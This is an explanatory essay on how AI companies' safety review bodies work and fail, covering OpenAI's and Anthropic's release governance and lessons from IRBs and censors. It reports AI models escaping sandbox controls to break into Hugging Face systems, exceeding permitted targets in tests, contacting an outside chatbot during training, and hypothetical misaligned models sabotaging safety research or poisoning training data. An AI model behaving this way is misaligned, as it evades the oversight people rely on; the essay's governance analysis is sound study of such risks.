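# Keeping AI companies' safety review bodies accountable and effective

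## What safety review bodies do and the two ways they fail

A safety review body is a person, committee or board, inside an AI company or attached to it, that examines a planned release or publication. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have such reviewers. They look at the evidence on what a new model can do, consider whether the company's protections are good enough, and say yes, no or not yet. Sometimes they review a text instead, such as a research paper or the rules for what a model may tell its users.

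A safety review body can fail by growing beyond its original job and answering to nobody, or by continuing to meet after it has stopped affecting what the company does. Its designers have to guard against both, but many safeguards against one failure make the other more likely.

### From training to release

An AI model gets its abilities from training. Computers first adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. In a later phase called reinforcement learning, they adjust the numbers until the model earns high rewards for completing tasks. Engineers do not write the abilities in one by one, so nobody has a full list of them when training ends, and the company has to test the model to find out what it can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI published something about most of the steps.

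Review starts with capability tests, which measure how well a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached the level the company calls Critical. After more tests, the company confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. It reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

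The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. At the lower level, High, OpenAI may not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the top level, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The required safeguards therefore depend on the capability result, and reviewers can intervene as early as this stage by disputing a score or asking for harder tests before anyone settles the level.

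The next step is safeguard testing, in which testers try to get past the model's protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, covers tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads). It also covers outside tests of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research.

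In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI was running its own test for a failure it already knew about, and a reviewer can learn much less from it about failures nobody has thought to test for.

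The results then go to the reviewers, who must judge whether the remaining risk is small enough given the model's abilities and protections, a question that tests alone can't settle. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's reviewers can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. This is prior review, which takes place before the company acts, whereas penalties and liability apply afterwards. The case for prior review is strongest when a mistake is hard to reverse. For example, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

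A company can release a model in steps. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers. When a release is staged, reviewers can ask the company to limit access to fewer users, or to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. After release, the company still searches for misuse and a review body can press for tighter limits, but the review body then depends on what the company's investigators find.

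A safety review that waits until training ends may come too late. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence on Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. By September 28, the company was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. If that becomes the practice, a review body will first weigh in well before the model is finished.

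During training, teams responding to monitoring alerts, rather than a review body, often make the decision to stop. When monitoring software raises an alert, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On September 20, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Monitoring catches problems that prior review misses, but only after they have begun.

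### Use inside the company

Staff at AI companies usually start using a model for code, experiments and data weeks or months before its public release, and some models are never released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think that definition is too narrow, because a model on public sale may also do the most sensitive work inside the company. They count any model that carries out privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. The difference matters to a review body because internal deployment ends once the model is public under the narrow definition,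 whereas under the wider one, assigning a released model to check training code is a new step that somebody should review.

Using a model internally carries different risks from releasing it publicly. The model has fewer users, and hardly any are strangers, but it can access much more. According to 日本時事新聞, a model in internal use at OpenAI can access the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure, and the company regards moving a model out of the isolated research environment as a major change in risk. Charnock and colleagues describe the worst cases, in which a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors.

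Two episodes from 2026 show how hard it is to judge this in advance. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the monitoring and then restored limited use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its model Claude Mythos Preview. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored use. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Monitoring caught the behaviour in both cases, but checks before use had missed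 what mattered most, and a review body that meets only before the public launch would have examined the models even later.

The law has begun to cover developers' internal use of their models, but only loosely. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including in building and testing other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployments. Stix and colleagues go further, proposing that each company set up a board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a separate team to support the board through technical monitoring.

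### What reviewers may do, and what they review

Companies use the word "review" for bodies with very different amounts of power. Some bodies have only a right to be informed. A regulator who receives a quarterly summary is roughly in this position, with no vote on an upcoming launch even if the summary is alarming. Other bodies advise, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the company's leaders can approve or reject. Others have stop power, the authority to delay or block a release themselves.

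Whether a safety review body is formally advisory or has a veto can be a misleading guide to its influence. If the chief executive always follows its advice, that advice works much like a veto, and good advice may accomplish more than a veto that nobody dares to use. The body also needs to hear about launches in advance, because it cannot stop a launch it learns about from the news, even if its charter gives it the power to do so.

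Reviewers' work also depends on whether they are reviewing a release or content. A release happens on a particular date, and the main question is what people could do with the model, or what the model might do, once it is out. Content review is ongoing, and the reviewers decide what a model may say or what a research paper may contain. A committee can't read millions of answers, so it writes general rules and leaves others to apply them, and a rule about harmful speech can be interpreted much more loosely than a test score. One body may well do both jobs with different powers. OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations on releases, but when staff disagree about whether to publish an account of a safety incident, the group decides, 日本時事新聞 reported.

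### Wrong decisions and failing bodies

Any reviewer will sometimes get a case wrong. A false stop blocks or delays something that would have done no serious harm. For example, an automatic test might flag a small model that translates medicine leaflets because the leaflets name poisons. If the reviewers then hold the model for two months, clinics go without it for no gain in safety. A false pass approves something that goes on to do serious harm. For example, reviewers might clear a coding assistant after testing it on single requests, and a gang might then use it to shut down a hospital's computers by splitting the attack into forty innocent-looking requests.

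Neither mistake means that the body itself has failed. Even a careful committee with the right powers and purpose will make some mistakes of both kinds, because it has to decide before all the facts are known.

A review body overreaches when it uses its power beyond the purpose for which it was given that power. Suppose a company sets up a committee to keep instructions for biological weapons out of its research papers, and the committee holds back a paper showing that the company's chatbot gives bad tax advice. The paper is embarrassing to the company but endangers nobody. A committee can overreach suddenly, after a hint from a manager, or through mission creep, in which it gradually expands what it reviews or the grounds on which it objects.

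A safety review body is hollowed out when it keeps its name and formal role but loses its practical effect. For example, a release board might meet every month and sign a form for every model, but get the test results from the product team only the evening before launch, with time to read just the summary. Three years might pass without a launch date moving. The company could still truthfully tell outsiders that it had a safety board.

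The natural remedy for the hypothetical committee that held back the tax paper is to let someone outside it hear the researchers' complaint and overrule the decision. But anyone who can overrule the committee for blocking a paper out of vanity can also overrule it for refusing to approve a dangerous model in launch week. If that person is the chief executive, the committee can advise against a launch but can no longer stop it.

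A board that approves everything needs the opposite remedy: fixed terms, its own budget, the final say, and a rule that product managers may not pressure it. The board could then delay a launch, but it could also delay anything else it disliked, and the people who might once have objected would no longer have standing to do so.

Some checks ease this bind by letting outsiders see the work without giving them the decision. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure makes developers more likely to keep to their own safety practices and lets others spot what insiders overlook. They cite David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A committee's judgement is harder to test this way than software is. Disclosing details of a safeguard can also help people or models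 evade it, so Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties. That seems sensible, though the public would find it hardest to recognise a board that reviews in name only from the summaries.

### Two older kinds of review

AI review bodies have only a short record, so it helps to look at older bodies that do similar work. In the US, a committee called an institutional review board, or IRB, must approve much research on human beings before it starts. Universities and hospitals run many of them. The members read a researcher's plan, weigh the risks to participants, check how the researcher will ask for consent, and then approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. Reviewing a model release is similar, because a committee judges in advance whether a planned act is too dangerous for people who take no part in the committee's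 decision. IRBs also have the power to stop a study, which makes them a good example of how reviewers use that power.

A censorship board was a state or industry body that had to approve a film, play, book or comic before it reached the public. Several US states had film boards for much of the twentieth century. In Britain the Lord Chamberlain, a senior officer of the royal household, licensed stage plays until 1968, and American comics publishers set up their own authority in 1954. Censors and AI content reviewers share a task, even though a bedroom scene is less dangerous than a recipe for nerve gas. Both read something beforehand and decide whether it will do harm, often under a standard that two honest readers would apply differently.

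Both comparisons are weak because reviewers at an AI company judge their own employer's main product, and the employer may lose money for every week they hold it. The censors mostly judged outsiders' work, and when they banned a film, a studio or distributor bore the loss, though boards funded by the industry itself are a partial exception. IRB members are closer to the AI case, since the researcher may be a colleague, but they stand outside the study, and a university seldom depends on any single study. The older boards are therefore likely to be a better guide to why reviewers stop too much than to why they stop too little.

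## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies

Executives at the leading AI companies ordinarily make the release decision, usually after advice from in-house specialists. The companies differ in whether anyone else can stop a launch the executives want. At OpenAI, a board committee can. Anthropic's board usually learns of a decision after the executives have made it, and its approval is required in only one kind of case. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (the maker of the Grok models) have published much less about who could stop a release.

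### OpenAI's advisers and executives

A review at OpenAI begins with technical staff, who test the model and write up what they find. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, gave this work to a Preparedness team, which reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

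The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, but only recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's executives can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

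The group's remit under the framework is narrow. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and the framework tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework covers internal use unevenly. A model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. One that reaches High in biology needs tight security during development, but needs protections against misuse only before external release. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

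One rule in the framework resembles an automatic stop but still depends on someone's judgment. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that when OpenAI placed Astra at that level, the framework still contained no Critical standard and the company was already planning to release the model. The group accuses OpenAI of improvising. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and its improvised safeguards may have been good, but somebody still had to judge whether they were enough for work to continue.

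The advisers' role is also voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the two frameworks complement each other and that the older one sometimes goes beyond the law. California can penalize OpenAI under SB 53 for breaching the newer framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, only the older framework makes the advisory group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards.

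On September 28, 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont does not identify who made the decision. Executives might have followed their advisers, or acted before the board committee had to, and an outsider would draw different conclusions about the company's safeguards in each case.

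### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, at first to make recommendations to the full board. That September, after a 90-day review, the company made it an independent oversight committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

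Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could act if the rest of the board disagreed.

The position of OpenAI's safety committee became stronger in October 2025, when the company reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. Under their agreements with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and may require safeguards, including halting a model's release. Its chair does not sit on the company's board but can observe all of that board's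 meetings. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter, who chairs the committee, regarded the agreements as largely confirming powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

The reach of these powers is still uncertain. Not For Private Gain notes that the agreements provide for a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's remit covers chatbots' effects on mental health as well as bioweapons and cyberattacks. On that reading, the committee could delay a product because it harmed depressed users, a danger that the advisory group's framework does not track.

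For a long time, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever used its power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He answered in May 2026 when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's turn towards profit. In the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He testified that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

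The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, but it is very thin, since the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays caused by requests for data may be the more important part of the testimony. A committee that can delay a launch by asking a question has influence even if it never votes, and a count of its formal stops will understate that influence. But such a delay leaves no decision for anyone to examine later.

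Kolter spoke of requesting delays, both to O'Brien and in court, but the agreements allow the committee to require them. The difference has not mattered so far because, by his account, the company has not resisted. It would matter if executives refused a request, for example just after a competitor launched a stronger model. Nobody outside OpenAI can know how that dispute would end until it happens or the company publishes the contract.

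In late 2025, every member of the committee except Kolter also sat on the company's board, where they had to consider its business interests. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. His appointment would meet the requirement as long as he stays off the company's board.

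In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. His arrival gives the committee a second member, after Kolter, who can question the technical evidence in detail. Its members still serve part-time, and critics doubt that it has enough staff.

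### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, specialists on the staff assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for development and deployment can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

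They then share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose special class of Anthropic shares lets it elect a majority of the directors. Neither the board nor the trust votes on the decision at this point. They could object, and a chief executive would be unwise to ignore the people who can dismiss him, but they would be trying to reverse a decision that had not required their consent.

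The timing makes this procedure even less of a check on a particular launch. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a release can easily fall between two reports. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. This officer, a single member of staff, is the closest thing Anthropic has to a review body with the power to stop a particular launch.

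The board and the trust must both give explicit approval if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's model adds little danger given what other developers' models already do. If a new model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon, but a competitor had already released one that was just as helpful, Anthropic might reasonably argue that its own release would change very little. But every developer can make the same argument about the others while the total danger keeps growing, so it makes sense to ask for a second opinion.

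However, the executives who would need the approval also approve the report containing the case for release. If they take a more optimistic view of their safeguards, they can base the decision on those instead, and the board and the trust then only have to be informed. This could happen without bad faith, because people under pressure to launch tend to be more convinced by the argument that requires fewer approvals.

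Anthropic's policy covers some models the public never sees. Its Risk Reports must include an internal model if the model's risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, which includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If staff start using such a model between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses this higher risk. The next report must then explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This scrutiny is useful, but it comes after staff have begun to use the model.

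Earlier versions of the policy appeared to constrain the executives more. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place, with an exception for cases in which competitors did not take similar precautions. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always have revised the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

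Some promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In April 2026, the company clarified that it may also pause in any other circumstances it thinks appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Only the people who already make the decisions can use that freedom, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to stop a launch against their wishes.

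The board and the trust have more influence over the rules than over individual decisions. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Over time it can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. These powers are considerable but too slow to affect a launch that is a week away.

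### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a project should proceed and on what conditions. Its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. Google's 2025 safety framework required the company to get approval from corporate governance bodies, such as these councils, for its response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The framework did not specify which body would decide in a given case, or whether senior executives could overrule it.

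Microsoft has a committee called Aether, which advises its leadership on AI. Under the company's 2025 framework for its most capable models, staff made a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates made the final decision. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could similarly ask for more tests, demand further safeguards or approve the release. Meta's best-known review body, the Oversight Board, makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram but has no authority over AI models. xAI's 2025 framework proposed to make particular people responsible for particular risks and described no committee that could halt a launch.

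These companies may have changed their procedures since 2025. There appears to be no public record, like Kolter's testimony, of reviewers stopping or delaying a release at any of the four, though they may have done so quietly, perhaps often.

Public information about internal use is also sparse. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outside testers had finished their work before staff began to use a model widely. One answer in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) was that the outside tests for cyberattacks, scheming and awareness of being tested had come first, and another was that the outside tests had come only after broad internal deployment. In the second case, a review body that relies on outside tests would have had little of that evidence when the company decided to deploy the model internally.

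| Who decides or reviews | Binding or advisory | Members' other roles | Internal use | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models; advises on safeguards | Leaders within the company | Covered for some risks | Not public |
| OpenAI: executives | Binding, unless the board committee steps in | Run the company | Covered | Pauses in training in 2026; GPT-6.1 Astra delayed, though it is unclear who decided |
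| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Several also sit on the company's board | Oversees development; explicit power to halt concerns releases | Two formal requests for delay; other delays after requests for data |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Binding | Both work for the company | Covered for the riskiest models | No public count of refusals |
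| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed afterwards; must approve if marginal risk is a major argument | Directors oversee the whole business; trustees elect most of them | Learn of it through Risk Reports | No public count of refusals |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Recommend; could approve some safety plans in 2025 | Work for the company | Unclear | Not public |
| Microsoft: executive officers | Binding in 2025 | Help to run the company | Unclear | Not public |
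| Meta: leadership team | Binding in 2025 | Help to run the company | Unclear | Not public |
| xAI | No review body described in 2025 | Not applicable | Unclear | Not public |

### How to design a review body

A company that wants a review body has to decide the body's role, legal status, members and resources, and how it will make and enforce decisions. Almost none of this is clear from a title such as "safety board".

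A safety review body may give strategic advice, oversee releases, interpret the company's principles or choose its directors. Anthropic's trust is unusual in that its main power is choosing directors. A body with that power can shape every later decision without taking part in any of them, while one that only reviews releases can prevent a particular mistake but can't replace the company's executives.

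Reviewers inside the company hear about problems sooner and know which colleagues to ask, but they depend on managers who can dismiss them or close the review body. Outsiders can speak more freely but may see only what the company chooses to show them. Meta tried to protect its Oversight Board by placing it under a separate trust and funding it several years in advance, so that an unwelcome ruling would not put the next year's budget at risk.

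Disputes over membership can end a review body before it has done any work. Google closed an outside advisory council on AI in 2019, about a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Terms and removal rules also matter, since a member whom the company can remove for an unpopular vote is hardly independent. Members also need enough time for the work. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, held two official meetings a year. That might be enough to comment on a company's general direction, but not to read the test results for a model that changes every few weeks.

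Voting rules can favour one outcome without anyone noticing. If a body needs a two-thirds majority to stop a release, a divided vote lets the release go ahead, whereas requiring that majority for approval would block it. A body that only executives can convene may be unable to respond to an emergency.

The hardest choice is how to enforce a body's decisions if the company refuses to obey. A company can promise by contract to follow them, but if it breaks the contract, courts usually award money and do not always order it to keep its promise. Rights attached to shares or written into the company's charter are generally easier to enforce. OpenAI's committee has power over individual launches, but that power rests at least partly on a contract that outsiders have not seen. The contract has some backing, because the nonprofit can remove the company's directors and the two attorneys general can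 hold OpenAI to the agreements. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has a firm legal right attached to its shares, but can't use it to stop an individual launch.

Reviewers with no legal power can still go public or resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning attracts attention, but a reviewer can do it only once, and it leaves the company with fewer critics inside.

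### Whether executives should have the last word

Executives know more than any board committee about what a model can do and what the tests missed, because they can speak directly to the engineers who ran them. OpenAI's committee depends largely on briefings from company leaders, so its members judge the executives using evidence that the executives' own staff prepared.

Executives can also act faster than a board. OpenAI's on-call teams have 30 minutes to check a serious alert during training, and no board could meet in that time. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

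Another argument for having the chief executive alone sign off on a release is that everyone then knows whom to blame for a disaster. If a committee also reviews the release, the executives and the committee may each be less careful than they would be alone. Executives may put forward a weak case and rely on the committee to find the problem, while the committee assumes that the executives have already checked.

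The main argument for giving a separate body the power to stop a release is that executives have the most to lose from a delay. They have promised the product to customers and investors, and they may have spent years building it. This makes them poor judges of close cases, even if they are honest. OpenAI's best-documented pauses in 2026 came after the Hugging Face break-in, when stopping was also good for its reputation. They show that executives will stop when the danger is already public. A separate body is most useful when the danger is uncertain, nobody outside the company knows about it, and a competitor is about to launch.

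A second veto makes the release of a dangerous model less likely, but it also makes it more likely that a harmless one is stopped. Suppose that the executives and a committee would each miss one dangerous model in five and wrongly stop one harmless model in ten. If either can stop a release and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one dangerous model in 25, but together they will stop 19 harmless models in every 100, compared with ten before. In reality their mistakes would overlap, because they read much the same evidence, so the committee would catch fewer of the dangerous models that the executives miss and stop fewer additional harmless ones. It would catch more of those dangerous models if it had its own sources of information.

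This favours using the second veto selectively. A small update to a model that writes spreadsheets doesn't need a board vote. For a model that could help cause mass deaths, or that could do most of a company's research, preventing one false pass could be worth many needless delays. Williams and Freund suggest something similar for Anthropic, with the board signing off before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would be a relatively small burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable.

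Their proposal has a better trigger than Anthropic's current rule because the trigger depends on what the model can do, not on which argument executives use to justify releasing it. Executives could still influence the capability finding, and the old policy shows why they might want to. An outside tester or a technical adviser to the board would therefore need the power to challenge that finding before it is used to determine who decides. The same trigger should apply to wide use inside the company, which usually comes before release.

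## Why reviewers become too strict or too lenient

A reviewer who can stop a release has to decide how much risk justifies stopping it. Two reviewers who agree on the odds of a disaster can still disagree about the launch, because they would face different personal consequences for being wrong.

Critics of IRBs and drug regulators have long argued that reviewers have incentives to be too strict. When a reviewer approves something that kills people, the public sees the deaths and blames the reviewer. The harm from blocking something harmless falls on the applicant and on the strangers it would have helped, whom nobody can identify. Reviewers therefore have a reason to demand more caution after every scandal, but never a reason to demand less. Each step of the argument is plausible, but some are much better supported than others.

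### The Johns Hopkins suspension

In May 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma and allergy centre, took part in a study of how the airways relax. She inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium, developed a cough and was in intensive care five days later. She died on June 2 (Gitlin, 2002, *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics*).

The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the federal agency that oversees IRBs, sent inspectors in July. They found that the researchers and the IRB had both missed published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage that a routine database search would have found. The consent form called the chemical a "medication", although US regulators had not approved it for use in humans. The first volunteer to inhale it coughed and was short of breath for eight days. The researchers gave it to others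 before those symptoms had cleared and before the IRB had heard about them.

The inspectors also looked at Hopkins's other research and found that most new studies were never discussed individually at a full IRB meeting. The medical school's two boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings, and some members had helped review studies in which they had a conflict of interest. The inspectors praised the members' commitment and suspected that the boards simply had too much to read.

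On July 19 the agency suspended federally funded research on people at most of Hopkins. The order covered about 2,400 studies, with 15,000 patients and volunteers and $300 million in funding, according to PBS's *research halt*. The agency partly lifted the suspension within days, on the understanding that Hopkins would review its studies again.

The case supports the first half of the critics' argument, since the false pass was obvious and the blame came quickly. But the penalty fell more on the university's funding than on individual reviewers. The board had also done too little beforehand, so some of the extra caution that followed was overdue. The suspension is a better example of excessive caution. Probably few of the 2,400 studies were as dangerous as Roche's, but an official who let them continue would have been blamed if a second person had died.

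Johns Hopkins University responded by adding boards and reviewers. By 2003 it had eight IRBs, five of them in the medical school, overseeing about 3,500 studies. Like several other suspended institutions, it also consulted the Western Institutional Review Board, a commercial reviewer, as Emanuel (2006) notes in *Research Ethics Boards*. A Hopkins psychologist told Gitlin that researchers on the main campus were "just more careful about things like consent forms and following procedures".

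### How IRBs came to protect their institutions

Universities already feared federal penalties before Roche died. Between 1998 and 2002 the government suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke in 1999, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The blog post *Astralcodexten IRB history error* traces the tougher enforcement to a critical report by a government inspector general in June 1998.

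*Regulating Human Research*, by the sociologist Sarah Babb, describes how institutions then adopted the most conservative reading of the rules and hired specialists to apply it. Federal auditors mainly checked whether a board had followed the required procedures and could document it. A board could therefore protect its university by keeping better records, even if this made no volunteer safer. Fear of blame made boards more demanding, but much of what they demanded was paperwork.

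Reviewers' fears may also exceed the actual danger. *Is the problem overregulation or one of overinterpretation by IRBs?* reports that Bernard Schwetz, who directed the federal agency after the crackdown, thought boards and university lawyers often over-interpreted the rules because they feared litigation. But Babb notes that lawsuits over IRBs are rare. *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman 2011), which draws on interviews with 46 IRB leaders, staff and members, suggests that boards differ partly because regulators have audited or shut down only some of them.

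Some committees have shielded their institution from embarrassment. *Reputational Risk, Academic Freedom and Research Ethics Review* (Hedgecoe, 2015) uses internal emails and minutes to reconstruct a case at Kingston University in England. A student wanted to interview women students who did sex work. The ethics committee approved the project after discussing the interviewer's safety, but when the supervisor asked for a fuller review, it added a condition that no participant could come from Kingston. The records contain no reason for this condition, which did not obviously protect the women but spared the university a damaging story.

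Hedgecoe chose his two cases because the documents had become public, so they can't show how common this is. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025, *Science Is the Thing*) believe that American IRBs in general are now driven "to preclude all potential criticism of the institution". They are researchers, and their evidence is largely their own grievances against their boards. The Hopkins and Kingston cases still show that reviewers can come to think of harm less as injury to the public and more as trouble for their employer.

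### Who notices a needless stop

False stops are only partly invisible, because researchers notice them. Some of Klitzman's interviewees described researchers complaining to the institution's leaders, who then pressured the IRB or sent studies to a commercial board instead. But nobody complains about a study that a researcher never proposes. One interviewee said that some faculty had learned to avoid vulnerable groups, so that nobody could carry out, for example, a naturalistic study of schoolyard bullying.

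The patients who would have benefited from a study are even harder to identify. IFP cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, led to several thousand deaths. Any such estimate depends on guesses about how soon doctors would have changed their practice, and no one can identify which patients would have lived.

Economists have made the same point about drug regulators, who can approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one, and who hear far more about the first mistake. The AIDS epidemic was an exception. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for and protested outside the US Food and Drug Administration, which then widened early access. Whether a needless delay gets noticed seems to depend on whether the people it hurts know who they are and can organise.

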